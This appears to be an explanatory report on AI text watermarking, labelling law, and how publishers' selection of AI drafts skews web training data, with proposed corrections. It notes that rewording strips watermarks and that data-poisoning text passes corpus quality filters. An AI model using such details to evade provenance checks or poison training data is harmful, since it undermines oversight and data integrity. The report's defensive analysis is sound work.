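A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model leaves in its word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several next words would work equally well, a model normally picks one with a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key's picks more often than chance would explain.

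Suppose a passage contains 20 choices between two equally good words. Unmarked text would match the key at each choice half the time, so it would match all 20 about once in a million passages. With only five choices, it would match them all once in 32. Short passages are therefore hard to check, as are factual passages and code, because they contain fewer such choices.

Changing one word can break several checks, because each check depends on several words. If a check uses a word and the four before it, and someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only 24 percent (0.75⁵) of the checks remain intact. The others match half the time by chance, so the text agrees with the key at about 62 percent of its choices, or 12 of 20. Unmarked text matches at least 12 of 20 a quarter of the time.

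OpenAI's figures show a similar drop. Its watermark, textGrain, caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target of 1 percent false positives, but detection fell to 17 percent after 25 percent of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A publisher who edits articles by hand, or has another model reword them, may therefore remove the watermark, while a content farm that posts raw output leaves it in place. Longer articles should be easier to check than these passages, which are about 150 words long.

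Text watermarks have spread quickly. In a November 2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Google watermarked its models' text and OpenAI did not, and it found no text watermark at Anthropic. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks. These apply worldwide, but six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for eligible users in the EU, though businesses anywhere can choose to mark text they generate through its API (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

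A developer can detect its own watermark but needs other companies' help to detect theirs. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes giving researchers access first. Neither arrangement is designed for a rival developer that wants to screen billions of pages.

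*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector. Using more detectors would flag more human writing by mistake. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written passages, and their errors were unrelated, about 10 percent of those passages would get at least one flag. The service would therefore need a stricter threshold for each detector.

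Puccetti also compares watermarks with signed labels in a file's metadata. Nobody can forge a valid signature, but anyone can remove the label, and it is lost when a publisher pastes the text into a web page. A watermark survives pasting but is easier to abuse, since someone can change what a marked text says while leaving enough of the watermark to make the AI company look responsible. Neither method identifies text posted before companies adopted it, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can usually switch a watermark off.

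### Labelling rules in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act is the main reason for the recent spread of text watermarks. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI in the EU have had to mark its output in a machine-readable form. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A company that doesn't comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

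The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced in June a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply. A co-chair quoted in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) said the drafters chose a threshold of 200 tokens because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. Many social media posts and product descriptions are shorter than that.

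The Act requires much less of the people who post the text. They have to disclose AI-generated text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and even then they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that a fully AI-written article can therefore appear without a label. An article about cloudy aquarium water would probably not need a label even without review, because the topic is not a matter of public interest.

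China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add a visible notice to generated text in many cases, and to put the provider's name and a content number in the metadata of files. Platforms must check for these marks and label posts accordingly, including posts they only suspect of being AI-generated. If the publisher had not deleted the visible notice, a crawler could save it with the article, which would make the notice more useful to a developer than the metadata.

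### Inferring what publishers selected for

Once a developer can identify most of the AI text in its corpus, it can compare what a model writes with what people publish. The method below is an inference from the selection formula of Ferbach and colleagues, and nobody appears to have tried it on real publishers.

When publishers compare many drafts, the average weight in that formula is the same for every text, so it cancels out when we compare two kinds of text. The logarithm of what remains is the gap between their rewards:

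reward gap = ln(odds in published output / odds in raw output).

In the earlier example, one round of selection raised the promotional share from 20 to 33.3 percent, which doubled the ratio of promotional to plain text. The reward gap is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69.

This calculation assumes that publishers compared many drafts. With the same preference but only two drafts, the share rose to just 25.3 percent, and the formula would give a gap of 0.31. A share of 33.3 percent could therefore result from quite different preferences, depending on *K*, the number of drafts.

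| Drafts compared (*K*) | Weight of promotional text, relative to plain text | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.01 |
| Very many | 2.0 | 0.69 |

The order of preferences is easier to recover. For any *K* above 1, a text with a higher weight gains more from selection, so ranking kinds of text by how much their share grew also ranks them by reward. The size of a shift can also rule out a small *K*. For example, choosing between two drafts could never make more than 36 percent of the published text promotional.

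The developer could train a classifier on equal numbers of raw and published texts, without deciding in advance which features to compare. If the classifier gives a text a 75 percent chance of being published, texts like it are about three times as common in published output as in raw output. The logarithm of that ratio estimates the reward, up to a constant. The classifier might rely mostly on website menus, added links or later edits, so the developer would have to remove these first.

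Sample size also matters. With 1,000 raw and 1,000 published texts, the estimated gap of 0.69 would have a margin of error of about 0.2. With 100 of each, the margin would be about 0.64, so the developer could barely distinguish the preference from no preference.

### Separating prompts from preferences

The raw output used for comparison has to come from publishers' prompts. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers in ordinary use are promotional, but publishers' prompts raise this to 60 percent, and 75 percent of what they post is promotional. The prompts multiply the odds of a promotional answer by six, and the choice among drafts then doubles them. In log-odds, these shifts are 1.79 and 0.69, for a total of 2.48, most of it from the prompts. A developer who compared published text only with ordinary answers would wrongly attribute the whole shift to publishers' preference for promotional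 drafts.

Detector errors can also create a false appearance of skew. If a detector catches 90 percent of promotional AI text and 60 percent of plain AI text, the ratio of promotional to plain text among flagged AI pages will be 1.5 times the true ratio, even if publishers post drafts at random. The developer could measure both detection rates on raw model output, which it knows is all AI-written, and correct for the difference.

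The source of the published sample also matters. A sample from the open web reflects publishers' choices, while one from a finished training corpus also reflects search engines, crawlers and quality filters. Comparisons using the corpus sample are more relevant to the next model, and comparing the results from both samples would show how much skew the later steps add.

### Tests that do not need the discarded drafts

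A developer without raw output can compare pages from before and after ChatGPT's release. Comparing the same sites keeps the subject fairly constant. He and Govindan describe employeebenefitscenter.net, which kept the same author name and topics while its typical post shrank from 474 words to 373 and became more formulaic. But a site may change in other ways at the same time. Among the WordPress sites that seem to have switched to AI text, 20.1 percent also changed their design theme, compared with 14.0 percent of the others.

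A developer can compare sites that switched with similar sites that did not. If the share of promotional pages rose from 20 to 35 percent on the sites that switched and from 20 to 25 percent on the others, the extra rise would be ten percentage points. That difference would still reflect both the model's tendencies and the owners' choices.

Grouping pages by owner helps separate an owner's selection from the model's raw output. If two owners used the same model with similar prompts, the raw output would cancel out when their pages are compared. Suppose half of one owner's articles are promotional and a fifth of the other's are. The odds differ by a factor of four, so if both owners compared many drafts, the first owner's reward gap is larger by ln 4, or 1.39. Grouping also keeps the developer from counting the 18 linked content-farm sites as 18 independent publishers.

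Shared advertising IDs and affiliate tags connect a small share of sites. In a study by He and Govindan, only 256 of the 2,093 sites with such a code shared it with another site in the sample. The sites' software can sometimes reveal connections that these codes miss. For example, the 32 sites linking to SAPE's customers all sent the same three unusual data requests.

A developer could test a group's influence most directly by training small models with and without its pages. The developer would replace the missing pages with the same amount of other text on the same topics, so that the models differ mainly in who published the text. It could then ask both models about cloudy water and compare the probabilities they give to waiting and to buying a filter. Several runs of each version would show how much the answers vary by chance.

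Such a test can easily fail to show an effect. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a collection made mostly of AI text, removed the most suspicious batches and trained a small model on what was left. Even without any removal, the model learned almost all the facts, because training repeated the small collection so often. The AI text had therefore done no damage that removing it could fix, and removing three quarters of the collection deleted some of the facts. A developer would need a question on which the group could plausibly change the answer, and a measure sensitive enough to detect a partial change. Even then, a large model might respond differently from a small one.

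### Who has the drafts?

The company that runs a chatbot can record the prompts and all the drafts, and see how often a user asked for another version. These records would supply the raw output and a good estimate of *K*. But they do not show what the user later posted, and the user may have compared drafts from several companies' chatbots. If a publisher runs an open-weight model on its own computers, only the publisher has the records.

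Website builders are probably better placed, because the same company can see both the drafts and the published page. When He and Govindan made their first Wix sites, they picked from suggested titles and set each post's length, style and number of images. Wix could in principle record all these choices. A developer would still need access to the records, and Wix's customers may not resemble content farms or propaganda networks.

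A company that wanted to use a chatbot's records would have to match published pages with stored conversations. Anthropic's watermark can't provide that match, because it contains no information about the user or the chat. The company would have to search the conversations for the published text, which could connect an anonymous website with a named account. The same records may contain medical questions, business plans or the names of confidential sources. Someone who asked for help with an article has not necessarily agreed to this use of their conversations, even if the article is public.

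A company could reduce the risk by doing the matching itself and releasing only totals for large groups, such as the share of promotional drafts that affiliate sites kept. Totals for a small group could still expose one owner's habits. The company could also ask publishers for permission, but the operators of stolen Facebook Pages would be unlikely to give it.

A developer could check for skew without private records by using publishers' own prompts. The operators of the network of more than 200 sites described earlier left their prompts in the sites' code. A developer could run those prompts hundreds of times on the model the operators probably used, then compare the answers with the articles on the sites. If the two matched closely, the operators were probably posting whatever the model returned and influencing the content through their prompts.

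## How could a developer correct the skew?

A developer who finds a skew can change the training data, train the finished model further, or try to change what publishers earn. Most of the evidence comes from small models. No study appears to have tested these remedies on a skew that real publishers caused.

### Removing AI pages

The most direct remedy is to delete every page that a detector flags. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages are AI text, and a hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of human pages. The developer deletes 21.6 AI pages and 0.76 human ones, which leaves 2.4 AI pages out of 77.64, or about 3.1 percent. Visokay and colleagues measured rates of 72 and 4.5 percent for open Pangram on English text. At those rates, about 8.5 percent of the remaining pages would be AI text.

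The detector leaves behind the AI text that is hardest to recognise. Suppose that 20 of the 24 AI pages come from older models and 4 from the newest, and that the detector catches 98 percent of the first group and half of the second. It still catches 90 percent overall, but it misses 0.4 pages from older models and 2 from the newest. The newest models' share of the AI text therefore rises from a sixth to five sixths. Publishers who edit their output would likewise gain share over those who post it unedited.

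Judging whole sites reduces the risk of mistaking human writing for AI text. When He and Govindan tested their method on 328 sites they had built from human text that a model had only polished, it flagged no more than three in any trial. A site filter would therefore keep most sites whose writers use a model only as an editor. But it could also keep a site that switched to AI text at some point, unless the developer judged the older and newer pages separately.

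A developer can also keep pages that may be AI-generated but sample them less often. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) randomly sampled training texts, giving lower weight to those a detector scored as more likely to be AI-written. They trained GPT-2 and SmolLM2, another small language model, on Wikipedia text and model output over ten generations. When the data was half human and half AI text, models trained on all of it got worse, while models trained on the weighted sample did not.

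The weighted sample even gave better results than the human text alone. But it contained about three times as many texts, which may explain part of the advantage. The method also needs plenty of human text. In addition, the experiments used AI text that no publisher had selected.

### Using older crawls

Developers hardly need to run an AI-text detector on pages saved before ChatGPT's release. Such pages are also plentiful. One public collection of Common Crawl pages from before 2023 contains 240 trillion tokens (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026).

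The drawback of an early training cut-off is out-of-date knowledge. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested each of six models on 3,511 cases. Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022, gave outdated answers in 190 cases, while the five newer models did so in 18 to 76. Facts have more years to change after an earlier cut-off, so some of this gap is unavoidable.

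A developer could combine old pages with a smaller set of new ones. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) studies a related approach, in which an existing model trains further on FineWeb-Edu pages from after its cut-off. However, AI text is most common in recent pages. If a fifth of a corpus is recent and 35 percent of that fifth is AI text, then 7 percent of the whole corpus is AI text. The developer could lower that figure to about 1 percent by running the invented detector on the recent part alone and replacing the pages it removes with recent pages that pass it.

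Pages from before ChatGPT are also skewed, because people had long been writing sales articles for commission. Training on these pages instead of newer ones removes the effect of publishers choosing among AI drafts, but not the effect of publishers' financial incentives.

### Limiting each owner's share

A cap on pages per owner would mainly affect large content farms. The 18 linked sites that He and Govindan found have more than 290,000 posts. A limit of 1,000 pages per site would leave 18,000 of those posts, and a limit of 1,000 per owner would leave 1,000. The per-owner limit works only if the developer can tell which sites share an owner, but shared advertising IDs reveal this for a small minority of sites.

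A limit on the number of pages can also miss very long ones. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, one host supplies 9.3 percent of the text from web pages but only 0.09 percent of the documents. Half of the web-page text comes from 37 hosts. The corpus records where each document came from, so a developer can limit the amount of text per host instead.

A generous limit of 1,000 documents per domain would affect about one domain in 800. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, and 14.7 million with fewer. The larger domains probably include major reference sites that a developer would want to exempt.

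A developer could also vary the limit with a site's quality, estimated from a few sampled pages as in Ostendorff's crawling method. In his data, the scores of three sampled pages correlated at 0.53 with those of the host's other pages. But a site with a high quality score can still have a commercial slant.

Limiting how much text each publisher contributes does little when thousands of small businesses share the same incentive. Each plumbing firm stays under the limit, but together they still publish a great deal of text that ends with a booking form. Replacing one content farm's pages with AI pages from many other owners also leaves the amount of AI text unchanged. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from its experiments that reducing the share of AI text works far better than drawing it from more varied sources, but its headline figures come from a simplified mathematical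 model rather than measurements of the web.

### Reweighting towards a chosen target

Reweighting keeps all the pages but changes how often the model trains on each kind. The weight for each kind is its target share divided by its current share. In the earlier example, one round of selection raised promotional text from 20 to 33.3 percent. Weights of 20/33.3 = 0.6 for promotional pages and 80/66.7 = 1.2 for plain ones restore the original 20 percent.

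This restores the old model's mix of articles, not the mix people write. If 10 percent of human articles on the same topics were promotional, matching that share would take weights of 0.3 for promotional articles and 1.35 for the rest. A developer might not want to match human writing either, because people also write too many promotional articles. The weights are easy to calculate once someone has chosen a target share, but that choice can't be derived from the data.

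Wettig and colleagues show that the best mixture of training data depends heavily on what the developer is aiming for. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and trained 512 small models on different mixtures of each set. They used the results to predict the best mixture for two common tests. For a test of knowledge and problem solving, that mixture contained far more science and technology. For a test of everyday common sense, it contained more pages about homes and hobbies, and many more tutorials.

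A mixture of training text aimed at both tests raised a larger model's average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6 percent. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its size times the amount of text it trains on. By that measure, each set of 512 small models took almost as much computation as the larger model, which had one billion parameters. A leading commercial model would take vastly more. But the nine tests don't measure whether a model recommends unnecessary purchases, so a developer would first have to write a test that does.

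The developer should calculate the weights after applying its quality filters, because the filters also change the mixture. Wettig and colleagues copied the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces, but not its choice of individual pages, and kept up to 84 percent of the filter's benefit.

Weights based on links take less work because nobody has to classify the pages. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) mixed pages from the most and least central hosts in the web's link network and improved on random selection by an average of 1.6 percent. AI text is more common on poorly linked sites, so that mixture may not reduce it.

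Reweighting corrects only what the developer measures. It can't restore a kind of text that has disappeared, and it works poorly for rare kinds. If 1 percent of articles about cloudy water advise waiting and the target is 10 percent, each of those articles must appear ten times. Mohri and colleagues cite research that found diminishing returns from repetition after about four passes.

### Choosing reference data

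When a kind of text has too few examples to repeat, a developer can collect more from outside the loop. Wei and colleagues designed an algorithm that chooses which reference data to collect and how much. The developer first lists the kinds of output to protect, sets a minimum share *θ* for each, and estimates the cost of one example of each.

Let *η* be the share of model output in the training data. In the simplest case, each example belongs to one kind. The algorithm assumes the worst, that the model output contains none of a protected kind. The reference data must then supply the whole minimum, so that kind's share of the reference data must be at least

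*θ* / (1 − *η*).

For a given *η*, the algorithm finds the cheapest mix of reference data that meets all the minimums. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The algorithm repeats the calculation for many values of *η* and keeps the cheapest result.

Wei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who preferred airplanes. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of the output. Images of these four classes cost 25 to 30 units each, while those of airplanes and cars cost 1. The algorithm chose a mix of 67 percent model output and 33 percent reference data, so each of the four classes had to make up about 24 percent of the reference data.

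| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal mix of classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Mix chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The algorithm's mix met the target and cost about a third less than the equal mix that also met it. Each round uses 5,000 images, so 8 percent is 400 images of each protected class, whatever the value of *η*. These images alone cost 44,000, and the algorithm saves money by collecting almost nothing else.

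The main weakness of this method is that it protects only what the developer sets a minimum for. The cheapest mix never needs more kinds of data than the number of minimums plus one, which is five here. At least five of the ten classes therefore get no reference images, and nothing guarantees that they survive. A developer working with web text would have to list everything worth protecting, including advice that nobody has thought to measure.

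The mathematical guarantee also applies only when model output is a tiny share of the training data, far below 67 percent. The result in the table comes from a single run on small images, so it shows that the method can work outside the conditions the guarantee covers, but not that it usually does.

### When ordinary training fails

Adding good data may not be enough if nothing marks which examples are good. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically. In each round, a learner receives new labeled examples. A share *α* of the labels comes from the previous model and the rest are correct, but the learner isn't told which are which. Ordinary training picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the examples so far.

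They proved that when *α* is above one half, ordinary training can stop improving before it has learned the correct rule. Suppose the first batch of data happens to leave out a rare case, and the model guesses its label wrongly. Each time the case appears later, the new label repeats the mistake with probability *α* and corrects it with probability 1 − *α*. The learner follows the majority, and when *α* is above one half, the correct labels may never outnumber the wrong ones.

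If a share *α* of labels comes from the model, the chance that wrong labels always outnumber correct ones after a rare case first appears is 2*α* − 1, or 20 percent when *α* is 60 percent. However, the theorem guarantees only a small lasting error, because its proof concerns a single rare case. With 1,000 examples per round and *α* at 60 percent, the guaranteed error is 0.0025 percent of all cases.

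Amin and colleagues also studied a simpler task, estimating an average. Giving all data equal weight works about as well as it would with clean data, up to a constant factor, when *α* is at most one half. Above that, the estimate improves more slowly. When *α* is high enough, giving the first, clean round full weight and each later round a weight of 1 − *α* works better. If 90 percent of the later data came from the model (*α* = 0.9), each later round would count a tenth as much as the first. This gives some theoretical support for relying more on older crawls.

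For learning a rule, they describe two algorithms that keep improving at any *α* below 1. One occasionally releases a model that guesses at random, so that the model's labels in the next round aren't skewed towards any particular mistake. The other compares each new label with the previous model's answer. If the two differ, the label can't have come from that model, so it must be correct. The algorithm uses these disagreements to learn where the previous model was wrong.

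A developer training on web data could use neither algorithm directly. The second requires the value of *α*, and the proofs ignore how much computation the algorithms take. On the web, a page that contradicts a developer's last model may come from another company's model, or from a publisher who asked for a false claim. AI text still makes up less than half of Common Crawl overall, but it may already exceed half on topics that content farms favour, and mistakes could persist on those topics first.

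### Does filtering still matter for very large models?

Mohri and colleagues found that a large enough model may do best with no filtering. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages saved before 2023 and applied five filters, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version and measured how well the models predicted other text. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

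Larger collections need far more computing before training on all the data works better than filtering it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the data kept by one widely used filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

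The researchers even added documents with the words deliberately put in random order. A large model, with 330 million parameters, eventually predicted text better with these documents than without them, except at the largest amount, eight times the original sample. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep good and bad text apart internally, so the bad text does not interfere.

This explanation gives little reassurance about AI-written sales articles. A model can easily distinguish shuffled words from normal prose, but a promotional article about cloudy water looks much like a good one. Mohri and colleagues expect that false statements in otherwise normal text would still do harm, as when enough pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France. They also say it is unclear whether AI text will be harmful, since their data contain very little of it. Their main measure, the ability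 to predict text, would probably not reveal a tendency to recommend purchases. The study is therefore good evidence that a large model can tolerate junk, but it provides hardly any evidence about skew.

### Checking claims

Quality filters do not check whether a page is correct. Zhang and colleagues ran text from Poison Fountain, the data-poisoning service, through the filtering steps of three public corpora. DCLM-Baseline's steps kept 0.1 percent of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0 percent, and those of C4, an older corpus, kept 50.8 percent. The filters removed text because it looked like technical documentation, not because of its errors. The Poison Fountain text was also more predictable than ordinary FineWeb text, so a filter that prefers predictable text would rank it above ordinary FineWeb text.

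A developer could instead have a language model compare claims with trusted sources. In a small test of this kind, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and asked GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 for astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and no page contradicted the answer for world religions.

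The test covered textbook facts on pages from before 2023, so it doesn't show how accurate recent AI text is. Reading every page with a capable model would also cost much more than running a small classifier. A developer could limit the cost by checking only pages on topics where errors are dangerous, or pages from publishers who profit from a particular claim.

Fact-checking also misses the slant in an article that contains no false statements. The aquarium owner's article may describe the clarifying liquid and the filter accurately but leave out that the water usually clears by itself. To catch this, the checker would have to compare the article with a complete answer to the reader's question.

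### Correcting the finished model

A developer can leave the skewed pages in place and correct the model afterwards, which costs far less than repeating pretraining. For example, it could train the model on questions about cloudy water for which the best answer is to wait. In the experiments described earlier, general chat training removed most of a slant towards one company, but even extensive retraining did not fully repair models that had learned from short, popular posts.

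Deleting bad text before training may not always help. Mohri and colleagues cite researchers who argue that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later, because the model represents it more clearly. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of sales talk, but if it is, a developer might do better to keep some of it.

A developer can only write examples to correct a skew it knows about. Examples that correct the skew for aquariums may not correct it for mattresses or vitamins. The people or programs that judge the model's answers can also bring the skew back by favoring skewed answers. El and Zou's simulated readers often preferred drafts that made a model less honest.

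### Changing what publishers earn

Search engines, advertising companies and social platforms can make skewed AI text less profitable before it reaches a crawler. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced new spam rules, including one against publishing outside content on a trusted site just to exploit its reputation. Gizmodo reports that another rule forbids using generative AI to make many pages "without adding value for users". Sites that break the rules can rank lower or disappear from the results.

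Google's spam rules now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate its AI-generated search answers, which could affect GEO marketers. According to PPC Land, Google added this wording in May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules already covered those answers.

Enforcement can sharply reduce an individual site's search traffic. GSQi, a search consultant's website, describes sites that lost visitors after Google's August 2026 spam update. One disappeared from Google's results for more than 14,000 search phrases. But these are selected cases, without a comparison group, and they don't show whether the owners stopped publishing or just started new sites.

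The rules also have gaps. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026) reports that the March update did not target paid or manipulative links, so it would not have targeted the main business of the 32 sites that link to SAPE's customers. In August, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that the company would change how it enforces that policy in the European Economic Area, after discussions with the European Commission.

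Because AI articles are cheap to produce, a moderate penalty may change little. Suppose an article costs five cents, earns one cent per visit and would normally attract 100 visits. If a search engine cuts its traffic by 90 percent, the article still earns ten cents, twice its cost. Only a cut of more than 95 percent would make it lose money.

Advertising companies can cut off the income by refusing to serve such sites. Entry requirements may already keep some AI-written sites out of the more selective services, which would fit He and Govindan's comparison of advertising companies. But DoubleVerify measured growth in ad requests from AI slop pages despite existing rules. Advertising rules also don't affect service businesses, which earn their money from customers.

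Payment rules on social platforms have a similar limit, because most of the specialised TikTok accounts described earlier posted AI videos without qualifying for the platform's rewards program. No study appears to have compared uploads before and after a platform such as YouTube began withholding payment.
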